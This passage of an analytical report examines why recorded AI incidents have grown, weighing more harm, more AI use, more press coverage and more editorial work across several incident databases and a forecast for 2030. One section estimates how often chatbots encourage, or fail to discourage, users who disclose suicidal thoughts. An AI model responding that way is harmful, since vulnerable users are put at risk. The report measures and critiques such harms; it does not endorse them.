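Some evidence supports each of the four obvious explanations: more harm, more use of AI, more press coverage and more editorial work. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. The evidence that harm has really increased is strongest for fraud and deepfakes. It is much weaker for the overall total, which depends heavily on what one editor has time to look for.

### Why a count is not a rate

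Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI (the "exposure"), how often that use causes harm, and how likely a harm is to be reported. McGregor co-wrote the paper. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million users in its first year and harms 100 of them, and the database records 10 of those cases. In its second year it has 40 million users and harms 200, and the database records 30 because journalists are paying more attention. The count has tripled and the number of users harmed has doubled, but the risk to each user has halved, from 10 in a million to 5 in a million. The count tripled because use quadrupled, risk halved and the share of cases recorded rose by half (4 × 0.5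 × 1.5 = 3). Someone who knows only the two counts can't work out how much use, risk or recording changed.

### Fraud and deepfakes have changed the mix

Some kinds of incident have grown faster than others. If the counts had risen only because journalists wrote more about AI or editors worked longer hours, every kind should have grown at about the same pace. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project that catalogues AI risks, runs an AI Incident Tracker that uses a large language model to classify the AIID's incidents. The model assigns each incident a type of risk from seven domains and 24 subdomains, based on the reports about it. It also labels whether a human or the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether the system was already in use, and it rates the severity of the harm and the system's risk level under the EU AI Act.

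Between 2021 and 2025, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year. The share that was intentional and the share caused by humans also rose every year, while the share that the tracker attributes to an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. Incidents involving video, voice or image generators have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half the total.

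*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article, used data from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* to show that reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. It also found that deepfake video had accounted for more incidents since 2023 than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. An earlier summary of the tracker listed false or misleading information as a growing category, but the current one doesn't.

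A falling share of technical failures doesn't mean there are fewer of them. If they stay at 50 a year while scams rise from 50 to 150, their share drops from half the total to a quarter without any system becoming more reliable. But the growth in scams and deepfakes is probably at least partly real, because it is large and fits with the technology having become cheap, convincing and easy to obtain.

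The accuracy of the tracker's categories depends on how well a language model reads news articles. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using only the reports and instructions that the model receives. The sample had one incident from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers then settled their disagreements, and the project compared eight language models' classifications with the agreed answers.

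The human reviewers often disagreed with each other. For ratings on an ordered scale, the project measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity (conventionally "fair") and 0.56 on the EU risk level ("moderate"). With the original instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus on EU risk less often than chance would predict. After the project clarified those instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five sets of categories.

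That result is weaker than it sounds, because the project refined the instructions on the same ten incidents. With only ten, one changed answer can move a score by ten percentage points. But the findings about fraud and intent depend on the risk and cause categories, where several models did as well as the humans without new instructions. The tracker is probably good enough to detect a change as large as the growth of deepfakes. Its severity ratings deserve less trust, because matching two people who agree so little with each other is weak evidence of accuracy.

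In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether public attention and the availability of tools could explain the rise in deepfake records. They adjusted the monthly counts of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 for Google searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted counts still jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high until the end of the period.

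This is the best evidence that recorded deepfakes have increased for reasons beyond publicity, but it is indirect. A tool's popularity among programmers is a poor guide to how many fraudsters use it. The adjustment also doesn't account for the possibility that editors started looking harder for deepfakes.

### More people use AI

AI use has grown. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. Recorded incidents rose by only about half in 2025, far more slowly than ChatGPT use. The comparison is crude, because many incidents involve deepfake tools and nobody counts the users of those tools.

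Mengesha and colleagues also estimate exposure and harm for conversations in which people in the United States tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Harm here means that the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. From this and estimates of user numbers, Mengesha and colleagues put the number of such conversations at about 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. OpenAI's figures also suggested that its models had become better at handling them, so the estimated number of bad responses rose more slowly, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Exposure tripled while harm grew about 1.7 times, which means the estimated risk per conversation fell by nearly half.

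These estimates assume that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. OpenAI measured its failure rates on "challenging" conversations, so the totals for bad responses are probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues assign only a 59 per cent probability to their conclusion that use rose while risk per use fell, and most of the remaining probability to the data being inconclusive.

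Data are better for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID was essentially flat between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, which the count alone would not have shown, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

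They also compared the AIID's monthly counts with the collisions that companies reported to California from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most four incidents in a month, while companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The number of collisions in a month was a poor guide to how many incidents the AIID recorded. The correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it wasn't statistically significant even after allowing for reporting delays of up to six months. Part of the mismatch comes from scope, because the AIID's series also includes some incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas with a human supervising.

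### More press coverage

Atherton told TIME in January 2026 that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. He also said that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those to the database. Booth quotes him as calling all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

If the press missed 90 per cent of incidents every year, the totals would be far too low but the trend would be right. The trend becomes misleading when the proportion missed changes, as it does when scrutiny increases.

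The chatbot conversations about suicide suggest how large the effect could be. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching incidents in the AIID in 2024 and 12 in 2025, a sixfold increase, while they estimate that the harm grew 1.7 times. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests, and three were broad accounts covering many users or chatbots. Incidents concerning individuals increased threefold, still well above the estimated growth in harm. These numbers are small, and suicides may not follow the same trend as bad responses, but lawsuits over teenagers' deaths had made the subject prominent news.

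News coverage of the AIID's findings may also add to its counts. In 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later The Guardian ran a story whose headline attributed the finding to a "study". Stories like that may prompt other newsrooms to look for cases, which the AIID can then collect.

In their editors' guide, Atherton and McGregor expect the archive to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They expect it to under-represent harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations, and harms that occur through routine administration. For example, a robotaxi that drives into floodwater makes the news, but a scoring system that turns down loan applicants from certain postcodes might never do so, even if it harms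 far more people.

The guide therefore advises editors to search local outlets, regulators' notices and sources in other languages. This makes the archive more representative but also raises the count. A reader who looks only at the yearly totals would mistake better coverage for an increase in harm.

A comparison with the OECD's automated monitor shows how much counts depend on the method of collection. In the spring of 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. The two probably draw on much of the same news. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a story that appears a week after the first report can become a separate event. It also picks up articles about general patterns.

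In the same search for chatbots and self-harm, the monitor returned 8 matching incidents for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of nearly tenfold. Mengesha and colleagues then removed duplicates and general articles, which left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

The OECD's *AIM* page showed about 17,629 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were dated 14 September 2026. The hazards included a warning from China's security minister about foreign spies and a United Nations appeal for regulation, neither of which would count as an incident in the AIID. The total was also unstable, falling to about 17,048 when the newest entries were dated 16 September.

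The OECD says on the same page that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is consistent with general growth in AI journalism raising the number of recorded incidents. The falling share doesn't show that AI has become safer, because more stories about stock prices and new products also lower it.

### More editorial work

The 148 records that editors added between May and July 2026 are the clearest evidence that the count depends on editorial work. The following tally sorts them by incident date.

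| Date of event | New records | Of which about Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 41 | 6 |
| January–April 2026 | 35 | 1 |
| May–July 2026 | 56 | 8 |
| No date | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 148 | 15 |

Only 56 of the 148 events, or 38 per cent, happened in the three months when editors added them. That is fewer than the 62 in Atherton's smaller batch for November 2025 to January 2026, so older events account for the whole increase. The late-July events that missed the cutoff might narrow or close the gap, but they wouldn't explain the batch's size.

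Atherton says some of the records came from searching older reporting and collecting incidents more systematically. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led him to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards in time. He wanted to see how the record would look if it included incidents that had received little or no attention abroad.

Fifteen of the new records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, although a few of them might have entered the database without the search. They include 14 of the batch's 25 records of political manipulation and influence operations. An editor who had spent those weeks on Slovenia or Paraguay would have recorded a different geographic distribution of political deepfakes, though Kosovo may well have had a serious problem with fake election videos. Atherton himself warns against using such clusters to measure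 how often harm occurs.

Croatia is another example besides Kosovo. According to the AI Incident Database's round-up (2026), the previous batch included four Croatian records about manipulated videos, one from 2023 and three from 2024. Searches like these are good archival practice and add events that really were reported. They also raise the totals for recent years more than for earlier ones, at least in the latest batch, where 41 of the 53 dated events from before 2026 were from 2025.

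Atherton does most of this work. As of 18 July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page credited Atherton with submitting 902 new incidents, anonymous submitters with 156, and former data editor Khoa Lam, the next named person, with 93. Atherton's 902 were about 57 per cent of the nearly 1,600 incident IDs that editors had created by then. But the leaderboard may not have been updated since the database had 1,460 incidents, because its figure for anonymous reports, 934, is the same as the one Mengesha and colleagues gave at that point. In that case, Atherton's share would be about 62 per cent.

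The archive resembles one researcher's collection with contributions from others. The count could fall sharply if Atherton took six months off, or rise sharply if he found a faster way to search, without any change in how often incidents happen. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to read, but some use keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate. These tools make it easier to find incidents that an editor would have missed a few years ago.

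Editors may also have more eligible events than they can process. In his talk to the US standards institute in May 2026, McGregor said of misuse that "we are approaching an infinity". If that is right, the number of new records increasingly measures how much editors can process. The nearly equal counts for the three quarters before May 2026 look more like a steady workload than a steady amount of harm. When McGregor appealed for sponsors in January, he listed adding new incidents and reports first among the things the money would pay for, so a successful appeal could also raise the count.

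### The forecast for 2030

A forecast that began at a hackathon predicts that the AIID will record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. It combines the AIID's yearly totals with the MIT tracker's categories. The 2025 data were incomplete, so the forecasters scaled up the partial total using the seasonal pattern of earlier years.

The forecast uses a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts of events. In the model, the expected total grows by a roughly fixed percentage each year, with a faster rate from 2021, and recent years get more weight. A second model divides each total among the seven risk domains. The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 45 per cent a year. The 90 per cent range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents; in such a method, thousands of randomly varied simulations would produce this range.

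The "6 to 11 times" comes from dividing that range by 215. The forecasters describe 215 as the total for 2025, but their table lists it as the total for 2024. The AI Index later counted 362 incidents in 2025, and dividing the same range by 362 gives an increase of about 3.5 to 7 times.

The forecasters tested the model by predicting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each from the years before it. Its predictions were off by 16 incidents on average, compared with 26 for a simple extrapolation. The model was more accurate only in 2024, when incidents surged. Each test looked just one year ahead, which is weak support for a forecast of 2030. All three results fell inside the forecasters' range, but this is unsurprising because they used the same three years to set its width.

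The forecasters assume that incidents will keep increasing indefinitely, and their model doesn't let the forecast for any risk domain fall, although reports of misinformation and discrimination had just fallen in 2025. They acknowledge that they are predicting recorded incidents rather than harm, and that one person compiled half the reports. But they also assume that the intensity of reporting stays stable, which the Kosovo search and the May to July batch contradict.

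Reaching the median forecast of 1,902 incidents a year would also require about four times the editors' output in the year to July 2026. Two editors working by hand could not record that many incidents, however much harm AI caused, unless the database found more staff or automated much of the work.
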